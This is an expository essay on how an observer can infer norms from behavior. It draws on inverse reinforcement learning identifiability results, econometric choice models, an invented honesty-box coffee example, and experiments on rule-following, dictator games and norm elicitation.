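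Learning the planner from behavior can also lead an observer to underestimate a norm. Suppose she learns how customers plan by watching them in an ordinary shop, assuming their reward is the value of the coffee minus the money they spend. If they return excess change because they think it is right, the learned planner will include a tendency to give money away. When she applies this planner to the honesty box, she will attribute some of the payments to that tendency instead of the norm.

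### What stays ambiguous when the planner is right

Now suppose that the observer has the right planner: customers are noisily rational and look ahead. Their *discount factor*, written γ, says how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Unlike the hyperbolic kind, this discounting shrinks rewards by the same proportion at every step and causes no changes of mind. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each situation. Changing the reward from R to

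R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

changes no choice. Here s′ is the situation that follows when the customer takes action a in situation s, and E is the average over the situations that might follow. This change is called *potential shaping*. It moves reward between points in time, and whatever it adds at one step it takes away, suitably discounted, at the next. What remains is the starting term −Φ(s), which is the same for every option open to her.

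For example, a customer might have a discount factor of 0.9 and value drinking a coffee at $2. If Φ is −1.11 while she holds an unpaid cup and 0 everywhere else, the formula adds a guilt penalty of 1 when she takes the cup (0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1) and a reward of 1.11 when she drinks the coffee one step later.

| | No guilt | Guilt, repaid later |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking a cup without paying | $0 | −$1 |
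| Reward for drinking it, one step later | $2 | $3.11 |
| Total value of taking | 0.9 × 2 = $1.80 | −1 + 0.9 × 3.11 = $1.80 |
| Total value of paying $1 and drinking | −1 + 0.9 × 2 = $0.80 | $0.80 |

Both customers gain $1 by cheating and will cheat equally often. Yet an analyst who read off the reward at the box would report that one feels a dollar's worth of guilt and the other none. The second customer is strange because she enjoys stolen coffee more than paid coffee, but nothing in her behavior shows this.

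Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out the size of this ambiguity in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With 10 situations and 3 possible actions in each, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. The choice probabilities in each situation add up to one, so they supply only 20 independent numbers. This leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each situation, which are the values of Φ. Nothing else is undetermined if the observer knows the planner, the discount factor and what each action leads to. The econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had proved an equivalent result in 2002.

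Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to predict. If the price rises to $2, the value of paying drops by a dollar for both customers, and they still behave alike. Predictions can fail when the consequences of actions change. Suppose an assistant begins to take back half of the unpaid cups at the door, without a fine or a scene. For the customer without guilt, taking a cup is now worth 0.9 × ½ × 2 = $0.90, still more than the $0.80 from paying. For the customer who feels guilt, it is worth −1 + 0.9 × ½ × 3.11 = $0.40, so she is now more likely to pay than to cheat. Rawat and Rust illustrate the general point with a self-driving car that learns its rewards in a city and drives well there, but may fail in the countryside because traffic behaves differently.

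The result also depends on what triggers the guilt. In the calculation above, the customer feels it whenever she tries to take a cup. If she felt it only when she got away with one, taking would be worth ½ × (−1 + 0.9 × 3.11) = $0.90, the same as for the customer without guilt. Cao and colleagues note that shaping is harmless for perfectly rational agents in every environment if it depends on the situation that actually results. It becomes harmful when the analyst averages it over the old consequences and keeps that average after the consequences change.

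### Recovering the total reward

The repayment of 1.11 cancels the guilt only for a customer whose discount factor is 0.9. If both customers had a discount factor of 0.5, cheating would be worth $1 more than paying to the customer without guilt, but only about 56 cents more to the other. With a sensitivity to money of 1, the first would cheat 73% of the time and the second 64%, so an observer could tell them apart.

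Cao and colleagues formalize this idea and prove that an observer can recover the whole reward, up to a harmless constant, if she sees the same reward at work under two discount factors or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Their precise condition for "sufficiently different" is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent test on a matrix built from the discount factors and the consequences of each action. The reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of independent equations it contains, is one less than twice the number of situations.

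They also prove that no number of environments is enough if part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. This may not be a serious problem for a study of norms. On a sunny day, a liking for sunshine adds the same amount to the value of paying and the value of cheating, so the observer doesn't need to know about it.

A bigger worry is the assumption that the reward stays the same. To vary the discount factor, the observer will usually have to compare patient people with impatient ones, who may not feel equally bound by the rule. To vary the consequences, she may have to compare two cafés, and a rule that customers respect in one may not apply in the other. If she then applied the theorem, she would mistake a difference in norms for a difference in circumstances. Cao and colleagues also warn that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in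 the data can become large errors in the inferred reward.

#### The econometricians' anchor

Econometricians have faced the same problem since the 1980s in *dynamic discrete choice* models, which describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options while considering future consequences. Their usual solution needs only one environment. Magnac and Thesmar showed that an observer can recover every reward if she knows the discount factor, what each action leads to, and the reward of one action in each situation. In John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacement, because the analyst specifies what a new engine costs.

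At the stall, the known action could be walking past without coffee, which is worth zero. The ratio of how often a customer cheats to how often she walks past then shows how much more she values cheating, including its later consequences. Knowing the payoff of one available action in each situation also determines the value of being in that situation. Subtracting the value of what comes next from the value of cheating leaves the immediate reward of cheating, including any guilt.

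Kang calls this assumption a normalization rather than a restriction, since it rules out no pattern of behavior. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous, because a wrong value gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions even though the model fits the data perfectly. Both are right, but Rawat and Rust's concern matters more when estimating a norm. If customers feel slightly mean when they walk past a struggling stall, walking past isn't worth zero. An analyst who assumes that it is will misstate the reward of every other action, and she can't detect the error from the model's fit.

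#### Preferences mistaken for beliefs

Both approaches also assume that the observer knows what customers expect to happen. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that newer methods that never estimate the frequencies still rely on it implicitly.

In the earlier example, a customer would give $20 to avoid being caught and puts the risk at 10%, so her fear of being caught is worth $2. If cheats are actually caught 1% of the time, an analyst who assumes rational expectations will value that fear at 20 cents. The other $1.80 still influences her behavior, and the analyst will probably attribute it to respect for the rule.

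An observer who knows the reward can instead infer the beliefs from behavior. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants only to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and attributed suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs about which serves work. Assuming the reward is reasonable in tennis, but not for the honesty box, where the question is what customers want.

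### What counts as self-interest

Even a perfect estimate of the total reward would not show how much of it comes from self-interest and how much from the norm. The most direct way to separate the two is to assume the selfish component is known, subtract it, and treat the remainder as the norm. The selfish component might be money in a laboratory game, or the task score for an artificial agent.

At the stall, this method needs customers' choices at two prices. Suppose that 80% pay when coffee costs $1 and 50% pay when it costs $2. Raising the price by $1 lowers the log-odds of paying from 1.39 to 0, so the sensitivity to money k is 1.39. And since customers are evenly split at $2, everything other than the price must favor paying by $2 on balance. An analyst who counts only money as selfish would report a norm worth $2. Yet the $2 could be made up like this:

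| What influences the customer | Worth |
|---|---|
| Respect for the rule | $0.70 |
| Concern for the seller | $0.60 |
| Fear of being seen | $0.50 |
| Habit of paying for things | $0.40 |
| False belief that payers get a free cup at Christmas | $0.20 |
| Trouble of finding coins | −$0.40 |
| **Remainder after subtracting money** | **$2.00** |

The true norm component is 70 cents. Four of the other items inflate the estimate, and the trouble of finding coins reduces it, so the estimate is not an upper limit on the norm component. If coins were hard enough to find, the analyst could conclude that customers had no respect for the rule when they had a good deal.

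Analysts who do the same subtraction can label the remainder differently, depending on what they are looking for. In the tennis study, the researchers assumed they knew what the players wanted and attributed the unexplained behavior to a false belief. A researcher interested in sportsmanship could have attributed some of the same serves to a norm against exploiting an opponent's injury.

#### Known rewards in MORAL

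In *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peschl (2021) uses a version of this method to train machine-learning agents. He assumes that the reward components for the agent's main task are known in advance, and defines norms as the other components. In his test, a simulated robot in a burning warehouse earns its task reward by standing on a particular square, while ten human demonstrations show it how to pick up lost workers.

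*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to several norms that may conflict. In its simplest experiment, the agent shares a small grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The designers specify one reward, 0.1 for every step the agent spends at the extinguisher. The agent learns a second reward from 50 demonstrations of people being rescued. The method weights the two rewards using an evaluator's choices between pairs of the agent's attempts. After 25 choices, the agent rescued everyone and spent its remaining time at the extinguisher. Ten choices were enough for it to rescue everyone, but it then had less time left for the extinguisher.

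This is good evidence that an agent can combine a given task with a norm it has learned separately, but not that self-interest can be subtracted from behavior, because the demonstrations contained no self-interest. They came from a program that optimized only for the number of people saved, and Peschl's earlier human demonstrators had likewise neglected the task. If the demonstrators had also wanted to stand at the extinguisher, the learned "norm" would have included that wish. To remove it, the researchers would have had to put the known reward into their model of the demonstrator and learn only what that reward didn't explain. Saving people, in the terms used here, could also just as easily be concern for others as obedience to a rule.

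MORAL is also subject to the ambiguity of potential shaping. It learns norms by *adversarial* inverse reinforcement learning, which trains one program to distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's behavior and trains the agent to make the two indistinguishable. Kang shows that this training can at best recover how likely the demonstrator is to take each action. Deriving a reward from those probabilities requires further conditions, including that each action's outcome is certain and that the reward depends only on the situation. Norms usually concern what a person does in a situation, so they violate the last condition unless the analyst can redescribe a breach as a separate situation, such as holding a cup that hasn't been paid for.

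#### Exclusion restrictions

Subtraction requires the analyst to know everything that belongs in the selfish component. With an *exclusion restriction*, she needs to assume only that some change in circumstances affects one motive and not the others. She can then estimate the strength of that motive from the change in behavior.

Suppose the 80% who paid $1 did so in a busy room, and only 50% of the same customers pay when they are sure they are alone. With k at 1.39, the motives for paying are worth $2 in company and $1 in private. If being alone removes all fear of being seen and changes nothing else, that fear is worth $1. The other $1 combines the norm, concern for others, and any habits and mistakes. To separate these, the analyst would need further changes, such as one that affects only how much the seller benefits.

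The comparison works only if the empty room removes the customer's fear and changes nothing else. But the presence of other people may also remind her of the rule, or her respect for it may depend on what they expect of her, as in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. The norm would then have less influence in the empty room, and the analyst would wrongly attribute the difference to fear. The comparison would also fail if different people came when the room was empty, since early risers may be more or less honest than other customers.

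The data can sometimes contradict an exclusion restriction. If having company adds $1 to the value of paying, it should do so at any price. When coffee costs $2, half of the customers should pay in the busy room and 20% in the empty one. If 35% pay in the empty room, the restriction may be wrong, but so may the assumption that customers are noisily rational or that they are all alike. Finding the predicted 20% would not establish the restriction, because the same share would pay if being alone removed 50 cents of fear and 50 cents of respect for the rule. The analyst would then mistakenly put the fear at $1.

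## Changing the circumstances so that the motives predict different choices

An experimenter can remove one motive for complying instead of waiting for the café to empty. She leaves the other motives in place and counts how many people still comply. If she takes away the camera, customers who paid only out of fear of being caught will stop paying, while those who care about the rule will continue.

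### The honesty box with one motive removed at a time

Suppose the owner of the stall tries three arrangements on similar groups of customers. In the first, a camera runs above the honesty box. In the second, she takes the camera down and tells everyone she has done so. In the third, there is still no camera, and a sponsor covers every cup that a customer doesn't pay for, so the owner receives the same money either way. Under each arrangement, she charges some customers $1 and others $3. All the figures are invented, and these customers are less sensitive to money than the earlier ones.

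| Arrangement | Share paying $1 | Share paying $3 | Log-odds at $1 | Log-odds at $3 | Worth of all motives for paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on | 80% | 50% | 1.39 | 0 | $3 |
| Camera off | 67% | 33% | 0.69 | −0.69 | $2 |
| Camera off, seller compensated | 50% | 20% | 0 | −1.39 | $1 |

In every row, raising the price by $2 lowers the log-odds of paying by 1.386. The customers' sensitivity to money, k, is therefore 1.386 / 2 = 0.693 per dollar. Rearranging the earlier formula, log-odds = k(N + A + S − c), gives the total worth of the motives:

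N + A + S = c + (log-odds / k)

At a price of $1, this comes to 1 + 1.386/0.693 = $3 with the camera on, 1 + 0.693/0.693 = $2 with it off, and 1 + 0 = $1 when the sponsor also compensates the seller. Turning off the camera removed $1 of motive, the fear of being caught (S). Compensating the seller removed another $1, the concern for the seller (A). The remaining $1 is the norm (N), as long as nothing else, such as a habit of paying, contributes to it.

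The calculation assumes that the motives add up, so that fear gives a customer the same extra reason to pay whether or not he likes the seller. It also assumes that k is the same under all three arrangements and that each change affects only one motive. The owner can partly check the assumption about k by calculating it separately from each row, and here she gets the same value all three times. But the data can't show whether a change affects two motives. For example, the missing camera might also convince some customers that nobody cares about payment any more. The sponsor could also distort the result, since a customer may feel sorry for the sponsor.

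The percentages alone would have misled the owner. At $1, removing the camera lowers the share who pay by 13 points and compensating the seller lowers it by 17, although the two motives are worth the same. At $3, the two effects are reversed. The formula also implies that 33% of customers would pay $1 even if respect for the rule were worth nothing to them, because noisily rational people sometimes choose the worse option. The 50% in the last row therefore does not mean that half the customers respect the rule.

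### Obeying a pointless rule

Few experiments on rules vary the price in this way, but many add or remove motives. Gächter and colleagues did so with 14,034 participants. Their framework, CRISP, is named for conformity and the four motives introduced earlier: respect for rules, incentives, social expectations and (social) preferences. It assumes people weigh all four but gives no formula for how they combine.

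Gächter and colleagues started with a situation that offers as few reasons as possible to obey a rule. A participant sees a circle, a red traffic light and a finishing line on a computer screen. One click sends the circle to the light, where it stops, and a second click sends it on to the finish. She starts with $1 and loses 5 cents every second. The light turns green after 12 seconds, but she can click before then. She reads in the instructions that the rule is to wait for green, and also that she will earn most by moving as fast as possible. The paper's supplement gives typical earnings of 35 cents for people who obeyed and 85 cents for people who did not. Participants are alone and anonymous, nobody punishes them for going early, and going early harms no other participant.

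About 66% of the 7,732 people who did this task waited. Some participants first had to answer two questions about what each choice would earn them, and 58% of them waited, compared with 70% of the others. Some of the others may have waited because they had not understood what it would cost them, although the questions could also have lowered compliance by making people think harder about money. In a version without traffic lights, where the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 60% waited.

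Judging by when they moved, participants gave up 48% of what they could have earned. For comparison, Gächter and colleagues cite 28% for dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide money with another, and 75% for experiments in which people could earn more by lying.

In one attempt to repeat the result, in 2021, the researchers ran the task again with 381 people from the same online marketplace, and only 25% obeyed. Gächter and colleagues discount this result because 60% of the participants seemed to be disguising their location and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Those with experience obeyed 15% of the time and newcomers 32%. Bad data could well explain the drop, but people may also obey only until they find out that nothing happens to those who don't. The main experiments give some evidence against this second explanation. When participants did the task three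 times in a row on their own, compliance went from 50% to 63% and then 59% among those who had answered the questions about earnings, and from 74% to 85% and then 83% among the others. Compliance didn't fall below its starting level in either group, but this evidence is limited because someone who always waits never finds out what happens to violators.

#### What people do when nobody states a rule

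People might wait at a red light out of reflex, boredom or confusion. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, who invented the task, checked for this in *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2015). Participants walked a stick figure past five red lights, each of which turned green after five seconds. 62.5% of them waited at all five, which cost them €2 out of a possible €6. For another 48 participants, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov replaced the sentence stating the rule with one saying only that each light would turn green after five seconds. Of these, 12.5% waited at every light.

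That comparison is more informative than the compliance rate alone. It serves the same purpose as the row missing from the honesty-box table, which would show how many people pay when they have no reason to. Habit, confusion and familiarity with traffic lights together produced about 12 points of compliance, and one sentence in the instructions produced about 50 more. The group was small (12.5% of 48 is six people), but sampling error could hardly explain a gap this large. Most participants waited because of the rule, though their reasons for following it may have differed.

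### How much depends on other people

One reason participants obeyed might be what they thought others do or approve of. People had such expectations even in this odd situation. Spectators' median guess was that 60% of earlier participants had obeyed, which was about right, and most spectators rated breaking the rule as socially inappropriate.

To find out whether these expectations affect behavior, Gächter and colleagues asked new participants to choose between obeying and violating the rule in five scenarios. For one group, the scenarios differed in how many other people disapproved of violations, from 0–20% up to 81–100%; for another, in how many others obeyed. The researchers told participants that one of the scenarios was true and paid them according to their choice in that one, so any of their choices could affect their pay.

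The resulting curves slope upward but start well above zero. When hardly anyone disapproved of violations, 35% obeyed, and when nearly everyone did, 56% obeyed. When hardly anyone else obeyed, 28.5% did, and this also rose to 56% when nearly everyone else obeyed. The averages conceal several kinds of people:

| Pattern over the five scenarios | When others' disapproval varied | When others' compliance varied |
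|---|---|---|
| Always obeyed | 19% | 20% |
| Never obeyed | 29% | 34% |
| Obeyed once the share of others was high enough | 30% | 31% |
| No consistent direction | 22% | 15% |

After adding participants from a later experiment, the researchers put the share who always obeyed at 22% to 23%. These people come closest to following a rule for its own sake, and the researchers treat the figure as a lower bound on respect for rules.

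The last row of the table suggests that many participants may have answered carelessly. Someone who tossed a coin for each scenario would have a 1 in 32 chance of obeying in all five and a 26 in 32 chance of showing no consistent direction. So even if everyone in the 22% group tossed coins, only about 27 in every 100 participants would be coin-tossers, and on average fewer than one of them would be among the 19 who always obeyed. Random answers therefore don't explain the unconditional rule-followers, though some of them may have clicked the same button five times to finish quickly.

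Whether 22% is a lower bound depends on the definition of a norm. Under Bicchieri's definition, conditional rule-followers can be following a norm too. If some of the 30% with a threshold think they ought to wait if most others do, then more than 22% of people have a norm component. If they only dislike standing out, they have no norm component. The curves look the same in both cases.

#### Watching others break the rule

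Reading that most people break a rule may have less effect than watching them do it. In another experiment, participants did the task alone, then repeated it with up to six other circles on the screen replaying earlier participants' moves, in 27 combinations of obedient and disobedient peers. Without peers, 77% obeyed in the second round. Seeing only obedient peers made hardly any difference. A single violator in a group of two or more lowered compliance by about 8 points, and six violators lowered it to 55%.

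Participants who had watched violators also broke the rule more often in a third round, when they were alone again, so the moving circles did more than prompt people to click. It is less clear what they changed. Spectators who had seen a group of violators rated breaking the rule as less inappropriate, and a participant who sees six people jump the light may also conclude that it is safe. The 22-point drop is the joint effect of changes in several beliefs. More strikingly, over half of the participants waited while everyone else on the screen went ahead.

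### Adding the other motives back

In their last set of experiments, Gächter and colleagues put back the motives they had removed, one after another. About 500 people took part in each of four treatments. In the second, breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. In the third and fourth, the donation was still at stake, and a computer also had a 10% or 90% chance of inspecting participants' decisions. Violators it caught lost everything they had earned in the task.

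| Treatment | Earnings from obeying | Expected earnings from violating | Share obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 35¢ | 85¢ | 55% |
| Rule and donation | 35¢ | 85¢ | 61% |
| Rule, donation and 10% inspection | 35¢ | 76.5¢ | 62% |
| Rule, donation and 90% inspection | 35¢ | 8.5¢ | 78% |

The donation raised compliance by about 7 points. The weak punishment, which still left violators better off, had almost no effect, and the strong one added another 16 points. Since 55% obeyed with no donation or punishment, the researchers conclude that respect for rules and social expectations explain most rule-following, and that the other motives strengthen it but are not necessary for it.

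There is good evidence that others are not necessary. "Most" is harder to establish because it depends on how one measures a motive's contribution. The rule-only treatment accounts for 55 of the 78 percentage points, or 70%. But as with the honesty box, percentage points can mislead, because the motive that comes first is credited with everyone who would have complied for any of several reasons.

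A rough calculation can express the motives in money if we assume that participants are all alike and noisily rational, and that the risk of punishment is worth exactly the money a violator can expect to lose. Going from no inspection to a 90% chance of inspection lowers a violator's expected earnings by 76.5 cents and raises the log-odds of obeying from about 0.46 to 1.25, so k, the change in log-odds per dollar, is about 1. The donation raised the log-odds by 0.28, which makes it worth about 27 cents to participants. Whatever made people obey in the rule-only treatment was worth about 68 cents, enough to outweigh the 50-cent cost of waiting and leave a small majority obeying. Measured in money, the rule accounts for about 40% of the motives for obeying in the final treatment, and punishment for slightly more.

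The 40% is not a better estimate than the 70%. The same model predicts that 37% of people would wait for no reason, whereas Kimbrough and Vostroknutov observed 12.5% in their version of the task. Participants also clearly differed from one another, since people who obeyed in one round were far more likely to obey in the next. But the 40% and the 70% come from the same four percentages, and anyone claiming that respect accounts for some share of rule-following should specify which kind of share they mean. A reviewer of the paper also noticed that the separate effects in its summary table don't add up to 78%. In response to an earlier request to test the motives directly against each other, Gächter and colleagues said they had not designed the experiments to do so.

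#### Did each treatment change only one motive?

The researchers measured expectations in all four treatments, so we can check whether punishment changed them too. Supplementary data from Gächter and colleagues show that spectators expected about 9 points more compliance under strong punishment than with the donation alone. People obey more when they expect others to, so some of the effect of punishment must have come through expectations. In the curves above, compliance rises by about 28 points as the share of others who obey goes from around 10% to around 90%, or roughly 0.35 points for each point. A 9-point increase in expected compliance would therefore add about 3 points of actual compliance, out of a total rise of 16. Ignoring expectations would cause only a small error here, but the researchers could not have known that without measuring them.

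Unexpectedly, spectators judged violations slightly less harshly when a donation was at stake than when nothing was. If participants felt the same way, the donation weakened the norm as well as adding concern for others as a motive, so the 7 points understate the effect of that concern.

The researchers also gain from obedience in every treatment, because they pay 50 cents less to each participant who waits. Probably few participants thought of this, but it means the task does not remove concern for others as a motive quite as completely as it seems to.

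Each treatment used different people, so the results also do not show how motives combine in any one person. The increase from 55% to 61% comes from people who would not have waited without the donation. The other 55% would have waited anyway, so the increase does not show how much they care about the Red Cross. Gächter and colleagues recommend experiments that vary the motives for the same individual.

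Nearly all the participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The basic result seems to hold elsewhere. Compliance was 60% among students in Nottingham, 55% in a Swedish sample and 53% among 10- to 20-year-olds in a Berlin laboratory. Researchers have not tested the effects of peers, donations and punishment as widely.

### Respect for the rule or for the researcher

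The most serious objection is that participants were obeying the experimenter. Psychologists and economists usually try to eliminate this *experimenter demand effect*, in which people do what they think the researcher wants. Reviewers of the paper suggested several reasons participants might obey. Online workers might fear a bad rating, which could cost them future jobs, or they might want to help science or show that they can follow instructions.

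Gächter and colleagues answer the point about ratings by noting that students in the Nottingham laboratory, who had no ratings to lose, obeyed at about the same rate. This helps but isn't decisive, because the researchers acknowledge that the laboratory staff knew who the students were, so the students may have had another reason to make a good impression.

Gächter and colleagues reply to the general objection about demand effects that these effects are what they set out to study, because every rule demands something. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had made the same argument ten years earlier, and had also asked why people would care about the experimenter's demands if they did not care about norms. Erik Kimbrough, who reviewed the study by Gächter and colleagues, also pointed out that people who obeyed in his own experiments did not score higher on a questionnaire about respect for authority.

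The reply answers the objection that participants were not really following a rule, but it defends less well the claim that they respected the rule. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's question has other answers. A participant may want the researcher's approval, which this scheme counts as selfish, or want the study to succeed, which it counts as concern for others. Stating a rule to a paid participant introduces both motives along with the norm, so no treatment in the experiment separates the rule from the researcher's wishes. The 55% who obeyed without other incentives may include many people who would ignore a sign on an unattended box. The same applies to the 22% who always obeyed, because none of the five scenarios changed what the researcher seemed to want.

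### Do rule-followers behave differently elsewhere?

If the task measures a general respect for norms, people who wait at the lights should also follow norms in situations unrelated to traffic. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tested this by having the same participants play standard economic games.

In a *public goods game*, four players each receive 50 tokens per round, and every token put into a common pot pays half a token to each of the four. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns the most by contributing nothing. Without telling the players, the researchers grouped those who had waited longest at the lights (the rule-followers) together and those who had waited least (the rule-breakers) together. Both kinds of group began by contributing 58% of their tokens. By the tenth round, the rule-followers were contributing 64% and the rule-breakers 29%.

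The researchers argue that rule-followers are not simply kinder than other people. In randomly assembled groups, average contributions fell to a little over 40%, and how long someone had waited at the lights did not predict how much they contributed. A kind person should contribute more in any group, whereas someone who follows a rule of contributing as long as others do will stop when they stop. This is a clever use of two situations in which kindness and norm-following predict different choices. The direct evidence that rule-followers stop when others do is weaker, since their tendency to respond more to other players' contributions was only marginally significant.

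Results from the other games were mixed. Rule-followers gave somewhat more in a dictator game with €16 to divide, but the correlation between waiting and giving was only 0.19 among 67 people. In a trust game, where one player sends money that triples on the way and the other decides how much to return, rule-followers returned more but did not send more. The researchers can explain this pattern, since people may send money as an investment rather than to follow a norm. But they inferred each game's norm partly from how people played, so a good fit is weaker evidence for their explanation. They later asked other people which actions were appropriate, and the answers mostly supported their interpretation.

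Another drawback of the traffic-light task is that it measures patience. People who described themselves as patient obeyed more often, and some participants waited before giving up. *A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) therefore introduced a task with no waiting. Participants drag balls one at a time into either a blue bucket, which pays 5 cents a ball, or a yellow one, which pays 10 cents. The instructions say that the rule is to use the blue bucket. Among 1,090 people in five countries, many put every ball in the blue bucket, many put every ball in the yellow one, and the rest were spread out in between. Patience can't explain why people give up money in this task, and the average rate of rule-following was still 56% in the five-country data that Gächter and colleagues cite.

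Behavior in the new task was also a better predictor of giving. Its correlation with the amount given in a dictator game was 0.31 across 180 people, but this ranged from 0.51 in the United States and 0.42 in the Netherlands to 0.06 in Canada. Each country's sample had only 44 to 70 people, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

These correlations show that obedience in these tasks is not specific to traffic lights or buckets. They do not rule out the possibility that participants are trying to impress the researcher. A person who wants to make a good impression will put her balls in the blue bucket and, a few minutes later, give a stranger a generous share. People with this motive will therefore produce the same correlation as people who respect norms.

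### Generosity that needs the right circumstances

Other experiments start with behavior that looks like concern for others, then change something that should not matter to a person with that concern. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber used a dictator game with two options. The dictator can take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or give each of them $5. *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post about the experiment on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that most people choose the equal split when they decide alone.

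In one variation, two dictators choose at the same time, and the recipient gets only $1 if both choose the selfish option. A dictator who prefers the equal split because she cares how the recipient does has no reason to become more selfish in this version. Her choice makes no difference if her partner chooses the equal split, and if her partner chooses the selfish option, she decides between exactly the same outcomes as before. Yet people chose the selfish option much more often in this version.

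In another variation, dictators did not know how their choice would affect the recipient but could find out for free by clicking a button. Someone who cares about the recipient should click, but many dictators chose not to, and fair choices became less common. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed this result with a *double-blind* procedure, which prevents even the experimenter from connecting choices to people. Staying ignorant lets people avoid an awkward choice, which some will even pay to do.

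Kuang and colleagues describe the preference for fairness in the original game as illusory. If "preference for fairness" means caring about how much the recipient ends up with, that is largely right, at least for the people who changed their behavior. Marginal Revolution goes further and suggests that people reveal their true preferences only when nobody can single them out for condemnation. This assumes that sharing responsibility removes only the fear of blame, but many norms also demand less of people who share responsibility or don't know what harm they are doing. A dictator who believes that she must not knowingly leave someone with $1 can keep to that rule by not looking. Her excuse may be a poor one, but a purely selfish person would not need it when nobody could identify her. The double-blind result therefore suggests an internal motive, such as following a norm with a convenient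 exception or wanting to think well of oneself.

These experiments are best at ruling out a simple concern for other people's payoffs as the motive. They are much less useful for distinguishing norm-following from concern for reputation, since a good excuse weakens both motives.

#### Allowing people to take

Some experiments change the circumstances by adding new options. In an ordinary dictator game, the dictator can give away some or none of her money. In a 2007 study by the economist John List, dictators were less generous when they could also take money from the other person. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov write that the dislike of inequality usually measured in such games almost disappeared. In *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* (2008), the economist Nicholas Bardsley also reported that dictators gave less when they had the option to take money.

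Concern for others alone doesn't easily explain why someone would stop giving money when she is also allowed to take it. Suppose a woman with $10 gives $2 to a stranger when she could have given nothing. She evidently prefers that outcome to keeping the full $10. Now suppose she is also allowed to take $1 from the stranger. This new option doesn't change what either of them gets if she gives $2 or if she gives nothing. If she now gives nothing, something other than how much money each of them ends up with must have affected her choice.

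A norm against doing the meanest thing possible could explain why people share less when they can also take money. Keeping everything is the meanest option in the ordinary game, but it looks almost restrained once taking is possible. This is the reverse of Hashidate and Yoshihara's model, in which adding a more generous option makes people share more. As in that model, reputation could explain the same change. People may also infer from the options what the researcher expects. Someone who receives $10 from an experimenter, along with a form that offers only different ways of giving it away, can easily guess that she is supposed to give some. She would be less sure of this if she could also take money. Part of the generosity in the ordinary game may therefore come from the wish to do what seems to be expected in the experiment, which is also why people wait at a pointless red light.

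## Measuring the norm separately from the choices

A norm against choosing the meanest available option seemed to explain why dictators gave less when they could also take money, but the only evidence for that norm was the drop in giving itself. An observer can avoid this circularity by learning the norm from people other than the chooser. She then needs the choices only to work out how much weight the chooser gives the norm.

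### Paying people to name the common view

If a researcher simply asks whether an action is right, people may give a private opinion, or whatever answer makes them look good. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, introduced a way of paying for the shared view instead:

1. Raters read about a situation and every action open to the person in it. They do not make the choice themselves.
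2. They rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. There is no neutral answer, since raters could settle on it without thinking about the norm.
3. The experimenter picks one action at random and pays $5 or $10 to everyone who gave it the session's most common rating.
4. She scores the four answers −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1, and averages them for each action.

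A rater earns most by predicting how the others will answer, so she has no reason to report her own view if she thinks it is unusual. But she might predict what people usually do instead of what they ought to do. Krupka and Weber reply that the ratings would then be very bad forecasts. In their study, 83% of raters called an equal split of $10 very appropriate, but only about a sixth of the dictators made one.

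Self-serving raters do not seem to be a problem either. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found that the role made no difference. But ratings do depend on the community raters are trying to match. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, applied the method to tipping and punctuality, where norms vary between countries. Students born abroad gave different ratings when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their own country. The owner of a coffee stall should therefore recruit raters who know the local customs.

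### Same money, different ratings

Krupka and Weber used the ratings to predict how a separate group of people would choose. In their standard dictator game, the dictator starts with $10 and can give any of it to the other person. In a "bully" version, both people start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both games offer the same eleven final splits, so someone who cares only about how much money each person ends up with will choose the same split in either.

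| Final split (dictator, recipient) | Rating in the standard game | Rating in the bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters judged every split that favored the dictator more harshly when she had to take money to reach it, especially moderately selfish splits. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more dictators would split equally in the bully game, and that more of the others would take everything, since showing some restraint would no longer make them look much better. Both predictions held. Excluding the few dictators who gave away more than half, 17% split equally in the standard game and 37% in the bully game. Among those who kept more than half, the share who kept everything rose from 40% to 52%.

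To measure how much the norm mattered, Krupka and Weber fitted a model in which people are more likely to choose an action the more they value it. An action's value is the money it earns plus a weight multiplied by its appropriateness rating. The 106 dictators behaved as if choosing a very appropriate action over a very inappropriate one were worth $5.66. The same calculation gave $5.68 for an earlier experiment in which dictators could leave with $10 without the recipient ever hearing of the game, and $2.67 for John List's game with the option to take money, where dictators had only $5 to share.

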